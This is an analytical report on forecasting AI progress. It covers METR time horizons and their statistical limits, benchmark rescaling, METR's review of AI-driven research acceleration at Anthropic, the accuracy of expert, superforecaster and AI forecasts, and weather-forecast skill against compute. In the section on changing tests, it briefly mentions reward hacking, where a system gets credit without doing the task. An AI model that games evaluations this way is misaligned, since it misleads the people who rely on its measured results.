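$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

METR's share contributes 0.732² ≈ 0.536 to the index, and the other 15 sources together add about 0.006, for a total of 0.542. The reciprocal, 1/0.542 ≈ 1.85, is the number of equally large sources that would give the same index. For example, four equal sources would give an index of 0.25, which has a reciprocal of four.

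Even the figure of 52 probably overstates how much separate evidence METR supplies. There are two results for each of the 26 systems, the 50% and 80% horizons, and METR calculates both from the same fitted curve.

Results from one programme add less than their number suggests because they share its mistakes. Suppose each measured horizon has an error of its own of about one doubling, and METR's choice of tasks and human timings adds half a doubling that is the same for every system. The average of $n$ results then has an error of

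$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + \frac{1^2}{n}}$$

doublings. That is 1.12 for one result and 0.52 for 52 results, and it never falls below 0.5 however many systems METR tests. If two independent programmes produced 26 results each, the same number of tests would bring the error down to 0.38.

If an error multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, the estimated doubling time does not change. Errors that change as tasks get longer do distort the trend, as do changes to the test partway through.

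Costa doesn't blame METR, whose careful documentation made much of the audit possible. He wants a second programme that tests the same systems over the same years. His index value of 1.85 sources describes his own sample. A forecaster who uses the ECI has a broader base, because it draws on 41 benchmarks, although METR's horizons are among them.

### When the test changes

When the best systems answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the old and new scores are on different scales. Benchmarks can also be faulty from the start. Costa's timeline of METR's tasks, ARC-AGI, SWE-bench, MMLU and others includes corrections, contamination (systems that had seen the questions in training) and reward hacking, where a system gets credit without doing the task. If correct answers to a tenth of a test's questions are marked wrong, a perfect system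 scores 90%, and a forecaster could mistake the defect for a slowdown in AI.

Test scores can change even when nobody edits the test. Costa cites work in which the same answers received different scores after researchers replaced the AI system that graded them. Scores also depend on how many tokens a system may use, and a fixed limit can change which of two systems ranks higher.

To link an old version of a test to a new one, researchers run some systems on both and fit a line from the old scores to the new. If the slope is one, every score shifts by the same amount and the trend doesn't change. Costa did this for the two versions of METR's time horizon, measured in doublings, using the seven systems with results on both. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If that slope held across the whole range, a horizon that doubled every 207 days on the old tasks would appear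 to double every 172 days on the new ones, even though the AI systems were the same.

METR's estimated pace rose when it introduced the second version of its test. *METR Time Horizons* treated the new estimate as evidence about AI progress, but Costa's slope suggests that some of the rise came from the test. The older, slower figure isn't necessarily right, because the first version had few long tasks and may have understated recent gains. Costa's sample of seven systems is too small to settle the question. Costa calculates that it would reliably detect only a slope that differs from one by at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems.

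In a second comparison, the result depended on the scale used for the scores. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with different questions and answer options, and six systems in the sample took both. When Costa compared raw percentages, the slope was 1.31, so gains looked about a third larger on the newer test. When he converted the same twelve scores to log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.98 and the discrepancy disappeared.

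METR's tasks also became too short for the systems it tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the upper limit of the estimate for that system was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. METR's second version has 31 tasks of at least eight hours. If a system has about a 50% chance of completing each, the measured success rate has a standard error of nine percentage points. If its 80% horizon is also five times shorter than its 50% horizon, a rough calculation gives a 95% range for the 50% horizon of about 2.3-fold in either direction. Narrowing that range to 1.5-fold would take about 125 tasks, and one human attempt at each would take at least 1,000 hours.

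The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 evaluations address the ceiling, but they also create a third scale. How well it can be linked to the first two will depend on how many older systems METR runs on the new tasks.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Companies hold much of the data missing from the public record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what an outside group concluded after seeing some of it. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased systems, records of algorithmic efficiency, figures on training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of merged code, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests.

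METR's headline estimate is that Anthropic's benchmark scores are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' systems. The 95% interval doesn't account for the choice of analysis, so it is too narrow for a forecaster who doesn't know which analysis is best. For example, a gain that would take three years at the old pace would take 33 months at 1.1 times that pace, 26 at 1.4, 19 at 1.9 and 12 at 2.9.

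Anthropic's slow start may explain part of the drop to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists Anthropic's unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among METR's reasons why its figure could be too high. For example, if Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year while the industry's rose by 14, and Anthropic now gains 19, it has sped up 1.9-fold against its own past but only 1.4-fold against the industry's. The larger figure suits a forecast of Anthropic's progress only if the company can keep up a pace that partly reflects catching up. The 1.4 figure is a safer starting point for forecasting the whole industry's progress.

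METR estimates that the pace has doubled on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasts because AI's contribution could grow as the systems improve, while the effect of a one-off gain from another source on the trend would fade.

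Several other measures of AI's effect at Anthropic give very different numbers.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimate of how much faster they work, October 2026 | about 12× |
| Code merged per contributor per day, spring 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8× |
| Researchers' total output, as inferred from the code | more than 2× |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9× |

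Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred the third figure from the second. He assumed that code is still as good and concise as it was before 2025, and accounted for coding being only part of a researcher's job. He presents the result as his own opinion, which others at METR dispute. Staff estimates are even weaker evidence, because METR collected them partly through informal Slack polls and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Asking more employees the same questions would not have fixed the framing or the coarseness.

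Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore use the 1.9 in a forecast but can't refit it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed.

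### What the unreleased systems changed

Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer systems that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express gives codenames for three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

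The unreleased systems had a larger effect on the shape of the trend. A forecaster who saw only a single jump at Claude Mythos in the public record would add the jump once and then extend the trend at its old rate. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of the newer internal systems rule out a one-time jump because they continue to rise faster than the old rate. Forecasts based on a one-time jump and on a lasting faster rise barely differ in 2026 but diverge widely over several years.

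People who had followed the subject closely were surprised. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. So better data changed forecasts, including those of people who already had more information than the public.

Private data can also change the outcome against which a forecast is scored. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. It also reports that the private version called exceeding two overall plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied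 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the systems of mid-July were low, but says those systems may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A correct forecast of when that threshold would be crossed could therefore have been marked wrong if it was scored against the public report.

### Benchmarks against work

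All of METR's main figures still come from tests with checkable answers. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such tests favor well-defined problems. A benchmark has to mark each attempt automatically, so its designers leave out work with vague goals or disputed results. He prefers figures from the AI companies' own staff. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths from January to July. Google released a similar chart for one period, and in November OpenAI extended its series with a revised method.

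Naam takes task lengths of nine and 16 minutes from these charts and compares them with benchmark-based estimates of about six and nine hours. METR timed people who were new to each project, and its tenfold allowance for this may explain part of the gap. If the full tenfold applies, a factor of three or four remains unexplained. That is about two doublings, or eight months if task length doubles every four months.

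The slow growth that Naam finds in OpenAI's figure between June and October is harder to dismiss, because a constant difference in timing can't produce it. But the tasks may have changed. As systems improve, staff may give them harder or vaguer jobs of the same length, and success rates at that length would then rise slowly even if the systems were improving fast. Naam adjusts for unclear and impossible requests, but an outsider can't check whether the mix of tasks changed. The revised method could also have distorted the trend, unless OpenAI recalculated the earlier months the same way. The comparison also covers only four months at one company.

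Being limited to short tasks doesn't rule out a large effect on research either. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up the company's work mainly by assisting people. A system that reliably does 16-minute jobs can still save a lot of time if researchers run many copies at once. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) were running at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. METR also points to signs that benchmark scores have sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects, the reverse of Naam's complaint, though it concedes that its index favours verifiable tasks.

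Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon does not mean nine hours of ordinary work. He has weaker evidence that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is widening. That claim matters more, because a widening gap would make the forecast growth rate wrong, while a fixed gap would delay every milestone by the same number of months.

### Which data would help most

If companies disclosed the training compute of closed systems, the number of systems in Costa's sample with both a compute figure and a time horizon would rise from seven to 26. This would help less than the increase suggests, because most of the added systems would be recent leaders, whose compute and software improved together, making it hard to separate the effects of the two. The disclosure would matter most for forecasts in which compute stops growing at its usual rate.

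Researchers could get more pairs by running METR's tasks on the 35 open-weight systems in the audit, all of which have compute estimates but no METR horizon. This would raise the total to 42 without any company's permission. If the group included small recent systems as well as large older ones, size and date would no longer rise together. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a panel of open-weight systems. The panel could also link successive versions of a benchmark, since anyone can rerun an open-weight system after a test changes. On his figures, 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions would be enough to detect a 10% change in scale, provided their scores are spread as widely as those he studied.

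Testing the same AI systems on the same items would improve almost every forecast of benchmark results, and it is cheap. But the largest disagreement is over how benchmark results relate to real work. Changing METR's tasks may have altered the measured growth by about a fifth, while Naam's comparison shows a 33-fold difference and leaves even the growth rate in dispute. Results from real work would therefore help most in forecasting when AI will take over research or other jobs.

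Companies would need to report workplace results more regularly than they do now. Each would have to publish the same measure every month, state how it estimates task length and judges success, record how much a person helped, and include a fixed set of tasks so that readers could distinguish the effect of better systems from that of harder requests. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish comparable figures, but acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to grade AI work is risky. Outside researchers can start on the open-weight panel now, but the workplace results depend on companies that have commercial reasons to withhold them.

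## How accurate have experts, superforecasters and AI forecasters been?

When data can't show which curve is right, people often turn to experts, who can consider things the curves leave out, such as a rumour about a training run or a change in a company's plans. Outsiders can't check all of an expert's reasoning, so the best evidence for trusting it is the expert's forecasting record. Superforecasters, a small group who have predicted geopolitical events with consistent accuracy, have the strongest records. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters separated events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

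### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasts, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote an account of it with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with rewards for accurate predictions and persuasive explanations.

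Many of the questions were about catastrophes and can't be scored yet. A few were about near-term AI progress, and the institute scored the first of these in 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI systems doing at least as well as they eventually did.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
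| Their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If a group were calibrated, its figures in the first three rows would average about 50% over many such questions, because results would fall above and below the middle of its range equally often. The superforecasters averaged 12% and the experts 30%. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions.

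### The expert panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results, including his own forecasts as a panel member. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. He estimates that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

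| Question | What others forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
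| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | a range that included the result | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | no directly comparable figure | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel's typical time-horizon forecast was close to a simple trend extrapolation. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 27 minutes. Extending that to the end of 2026 gives about 2.5 hours with METR's original 207-day doubling time and nearly seven hours with the later 131-day figure. Most forecasters were close to the first estimate, and Todd was close to the second.

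Todd explains his errors in a similar way. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also underestimated small gains in low benchmark scores. On the lower part of an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

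### Would other questions change the ranking?

Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026, though several were for the end of the year. By October, results could show that a December forecast was too low but rarely that it was too high, which favours forecasters who expected fast progress. For example, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high, but it can't count as a miss until the year is over. The forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low regardless of the timing, since AI systems had beaten them a full year early.

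The results also depend on the subjects covered. Most questions in the table are about benchmarks or revenue, which rose quickly. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Adding more questions of that kind would narrow the gap between the groups and penalise anyone who had predicted an early economic upheaval. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on other measures, such as compute.

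Accuracy also depends on the period, because all the capability questions depend on the same underlying progress. If AI as a whole improves faster than people expect, their forecasts for mathematics, coding and time horizons will all be too low, so five misses aren't independent evidence. Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

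Experts did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and in Todd's comparison, so that part of the ranking has reasonable support. But experts who simply expected faster progress would have done better in any period of fast progress. Where company leaders rank is much less certain. Their public statements are mostly loose predictions about dates, without the probabilities that a Brier score needs, and the ones that came true are easier to remember. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics. Scoring company leaders as a group would require collecting all their predictions before knowing the results.

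Forecasters also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% confidence intervals on AI questions, including what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest by 2027. Readers could give a range as wide as 0% to 100%, but their answers to this question were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can be right.

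### What a change of wording does

The 2047 and 2116 dates came from a survey by AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The 2047 date is the forecast for when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2116 date is the forecast for when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

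AI Impacts asked different respondents each question. Those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of obstacles to automation. The 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions is far larger than the differences between groups of forecasters, so a single date from such a survey is a poor basis for a plan.

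Forecasts on narrower questions have been more accurate. The first AI Impacts survey asked 352 researchers about 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the answers six years later and judged the researchers' overall sense of the pace of progress "just right".

Forecasts can still be far off when the question is specific. In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Experts may take several years to validate the proof, so the size of the error depends on whether "solved" means that a proof exists or that mathematicians have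 accepted it.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster usually combines a general AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a "scaffold", a program that guides the system through a long research process. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the hedge fund Bridgewater.

Several copies of the AI system work on the same question independently. Each copy searches for information, using what it finds to choose its next search, then writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. These probabilities can differ a lot, because one copy may miss an important article or start from the wrong historical rate.

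Combining the estimates reduces these errors. If $p_i$ are the probabilities from $n$ copies, $\bar p$ is their average and $o$ is the outcome (1 or 0), then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 = (\bar p - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the average penalty of the separate estimates, and the first term on the right is the penalty of their average. The averaged forecast's penalty is lower by exactly the spread among the estimates. For example, if four copies answer 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, their penalties average 0.135, while the average forecast of 65% has a penalty of 0.1225. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the copies share.

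Alur and colleagues tried to improve on the average of estimates from copies of an AI forecaster by having an AI system read them all and choose a final number. This did worse than the average because the system gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a "supervisor" that looks for points on which the copies disagree and searches for facts that could settle them.

The last step corrects the calibration. Alur and colleagues found that AI systems hedge towards 50%, perhaps giving 60% to an event whose true probability is about 85%. A standard correction, Platt scaling, moves each probability $p$ to

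$$p^* = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

The developer estimates $a$ and $b$ from questions with known answers. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, 80% becomes 94%, and 10% becomes about 1%. The correction helps only if the original forecasts were too cautious, and it would make well-calibrated ones worse.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which FutureSearch's AI forecaster estimated the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used five minutes and $8 of computing to arrive at 7%, and it listed 212 sources. A competing system from Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters sometimes costs more than $10,000 and takes about a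 week.

### ForecastBench over time

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly tests AI systems on new questions about future events. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. An automatic process generates the other half from data series, such as whether a particular inflation measure will have risen by a certain date. The answers don't exist when the systems respond, so they can't have appeared in the training data.

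Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported the results in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). They adjusted the Brier scores for question difficulty because the forecasters had answered different sets of questions. The last column is skill relative to a constant forecast of 50%.

| Forecaster | Date | Adjusted Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 0.131 | 0.48 |
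| GPT-4.5 | released February 2025 | 0.101 | 0.60 |
| Superforecasters (median) | forecasts made in 2024 | 0.081 | 0.68 |

The best AI systems were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year.

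GPT-4.5's score partly reflects other people's forecasts, because the prompt for market questions included the current market price and GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its answers had a 0.994 correlation with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The yearly gain on market questions was 0.015 for systems given the prices and 0.036 for systems without them. Including the price makes the scores of old and new systems more similar, because both can copy it.

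### What more compute bought

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, which were released 23 months apart. If it grew 4.1-fold a year, the average for notable AI systems, GPT-4.5 used roughly 15 times as much as GPT-4. If software also became six times more efficient each year, effective compute grew about 460-fold. The Brier score fell by 0.030, or 23%, between the two models.

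At those rates, every tenfold increase in training compute came with an improvement of about 0.026, and every tenfold increase in effective compute with about 0.011. These gains are small compared with the growth in inputs. The figures don't isolate the effect of compute, because better data and methods arrived at the same time and the copied prices distort the scores.

Results from Metaculus were even less regular. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of its best human forecasters, the "pros", answers the same questions as a team of the best AI forecasters, or "bots". On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

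$$100 \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for the actual outcome}}{\text{pros' probability for the actual outcome}}.$$

A score of zero means equal accuracy. The average score over all questions has changed as follows, according to Metaculus and, for the most recent season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score against pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
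| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. The bots showed no improvement over the first four seasons, although developers released much stronger AI systems meanwhile. Metaculus notes that the intervals are wide enough for the true score to have been about −15 throughout. The gap then almost disappeared within a year.

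Running an AI system for longer has a clearer effect. Metaculus entered a standard version of eight AI systems and a version of each set to reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight comparisons. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, although the comparisons aren't fully independent because they used the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 without, on a scale that compares each bot with the others.

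Newer systems did not always rank higher. Metaculus's bots used the same prompt with different AI systems, and the one built on GPT-5.1 came first, ahead of the one built on the later GPT-5.2. The o3 bot, which had led the field a year earlier, came fourth. The differences among the top four were too small to establish an order.

### Search, combining and calibration

Alur and colleagues measured the gains from better search on ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known. They tested two commercial search services, each with a fixed and an adaptive method. In the fixed method, the AI system wrote three searches at the start and used the results. In the adaptive method, it could keep searching based on what it found.

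| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Service B, fixed | 0.1217 |
| Service B, adaptive | 0.1182 |
| Service A, fixed | 0.1174 |
| Service A, adaptive | 0.1140 |

The best search improved the score by 0.009 and the worst by almost nothing, which may explain why some earlier studies found that search didn't help. This test left out the supervisor's check and the calibration step. The complete system scored 0.1076, which suggests that those two steps together improved the score by about 0.006. The total improvement of about 0.015 is close to the 0.016 that the best AI systems gained in a year on ForecastBench, although the two figures are based on different questions and different versions of the score.

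Search made a larger difference on the 76 questions from prediction markets. It reduced the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 without the market price, and from 0.103 to 0.075 with it. Using the market price as the forecast would have scored 0.096. An AI forecaster therefore depends more on search when it has no market price, because a good price supplies some of the same information.

Some of the measured gain may come from leaks, because a web page that looks old can contain the answer. Alur and colleagues checked 502 sets of search results by hand and found leaked information in 25. They also ran a smaller test on markets that were still open, where leaks were impossible, and the system was again competitive with market prices.

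The gains were smaller on questions from busy prediction markets about politics, economics and technology. The complete system scored 0.1258, compared with 0.1324 for OpenAI's o3 alone, but the market price was more accurate than either, at 0.1106. Combining the system's forecast with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecast contained information that the price did not.

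Metaculus's results on search are less encouraging. It entered eleven bots that used the same AI system with different ways of searching, and their scores were too close to rank. Alur and colleagues used different questions, a different AI system and different search services, so the two results don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that the choice of search service matters less than how the forecaster uses it.

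Combining bots helps only up to a point. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.5 against the pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Teams larger than ten did worse. Wilson reports that in the summer the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Each extra bot adds some spread to the forecasts, and averaging benefits from that spread. But weak bots also raise the average penalty, which eventually outweighs the benefit.

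Scaffolds have become more useful as the AI systems inside them have improved. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot ranked 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn, and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Relative to the size of the field, its last two ranks were the same, so most of the change happened in 2025. After surveying developers in autumn 2025, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the leading AI systems.

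Money spent on the scaffold doesn't guarantee a good result. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His budget doesn't include the cost of training general AI systems, which their developers had already paid.

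### AI forecasters and the best humans in late 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. This was four months earlier than Bastani and colleagues had projected, but well within the interval around their projection.

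"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. Humans could still have a modest lead that the benchmark has too few questions to detect.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment employs many superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so a statistical adjustment has to link their scores through other AI systems. The superforecasters' score on market questions, which makes up half their total, is based on only 57 resolved questions. The institute planned to collect new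 human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Metaculus's tournaments avoid this problem because humans and bots answer the same questions in the same week. According to Wilson's figures, the pros still led in summer 2026, but their lead was well within what chance could produce. Individual pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

On 5 September 2026 AI forecasters finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. It was the first time an AI had won, and Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15%. A single cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Part-way through the summer cup, only two of the ten best humans from the spring were in the top ten again. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions resolve within about four months,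 so the result is weak evidence about forecasts over several years.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best humans on short-range questions, with the humans perhaps slightly ahead. The AI forecasters are much faster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, reports that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also reports that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or rely too much on their own reasoning, as people do.

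### Have AI forecasters been tested on AI?

Nobody appears to have published a separate score for AI forecasters on questions about AI progress. ForecastBench takes its data questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Metaculus includes questions about AI but breaks down its results by question type rather than subject. Alur and colleagues included AI developments in their questions from busy markets but reported one score for the whole set. GPT-5's skill of 0.31 to 0.36 in Park and colleagues' experiment came from predicting the scores of AI systems that already existed.

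Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If mathematicians accept the September proof, that forecast will receive a penalty of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute and elsewhere disagree about what these misses mean, according to the same article. Some see no special problem. A good forecaster should be wrong on 5% of the events they rate 95% likely, and because all AI capabilities rise together, several misses may come from one piece of bad luck. Others think the standard method suits AI badly. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust slightly for present circumstances, which works for elections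 and wars but underestimates a quantity that keeps doubling. Someone who took scaling laws seriously would have done better.

The record favours the second explanation. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in the 2022 tournament, in the earlier Metaculus tournament and on the expert panel, and they did not all have the same information. But these forecasts all overlapped with one long period of rapid progress, so the same method could become accurate if progress slowed.

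Telling an AI forecaster to expect faster progress doesn't fix the problem. The institute's experts said that if a user asks it to adopt the view of people who expect rapid AI progress, it raises its probabilities on every AI question without working out what that view implies. A user could instead ask what would follow if very capable AI arrived by 2030, but AI forecasters of about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Metaculus could begin to measure how accurate forecasters are on this subject by scoring bots and pros separately on the AI questions in its past tournaments. It would also need to separate questions about what AI systems can do from questions about companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date.

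## Why does forecast skill rise slowly when resources grow fast?

AI forecasters have improved by only about 0.026 Brier points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Weather forecasting has a much longer record and has also improved slowly, even though meteorologists have compared forecasts with outcomes every day for decades and their computers have become billions of times more powerful.

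### One day per decade

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, measure skill by comparing forecast and actual patterns of high and low pressure about five kilometres up. They subtract what is usual for the place and season from both patterns, then calculate the correlation between the results. A forecast counts as useful if the correlation is above 60%. For lead times of three to ten days, forecasters have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as good as a five-day forecast in 2005.

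*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from NOAA, the US weather agency, whose computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. For both three-day and seven-day forecasts, the error fell by about a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power.

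Their results also imply that ten times the compute extends a forecast by about 0.7 of a day at the same error, since each extra day of lead time adds a little under half a degree to the error when compute is held fixed. Thompson and colleagues estimate that NOAA's compute grew 48% a year, or tenfold about every six years, which implies a gain of 1.2 days per decade. Their trillion-fold total implies faster growth of 57% a year, and a gain of about 1.4 days per decade. Both gains are close to the one found by Bauer and colleagues, who used a different measure of skill.

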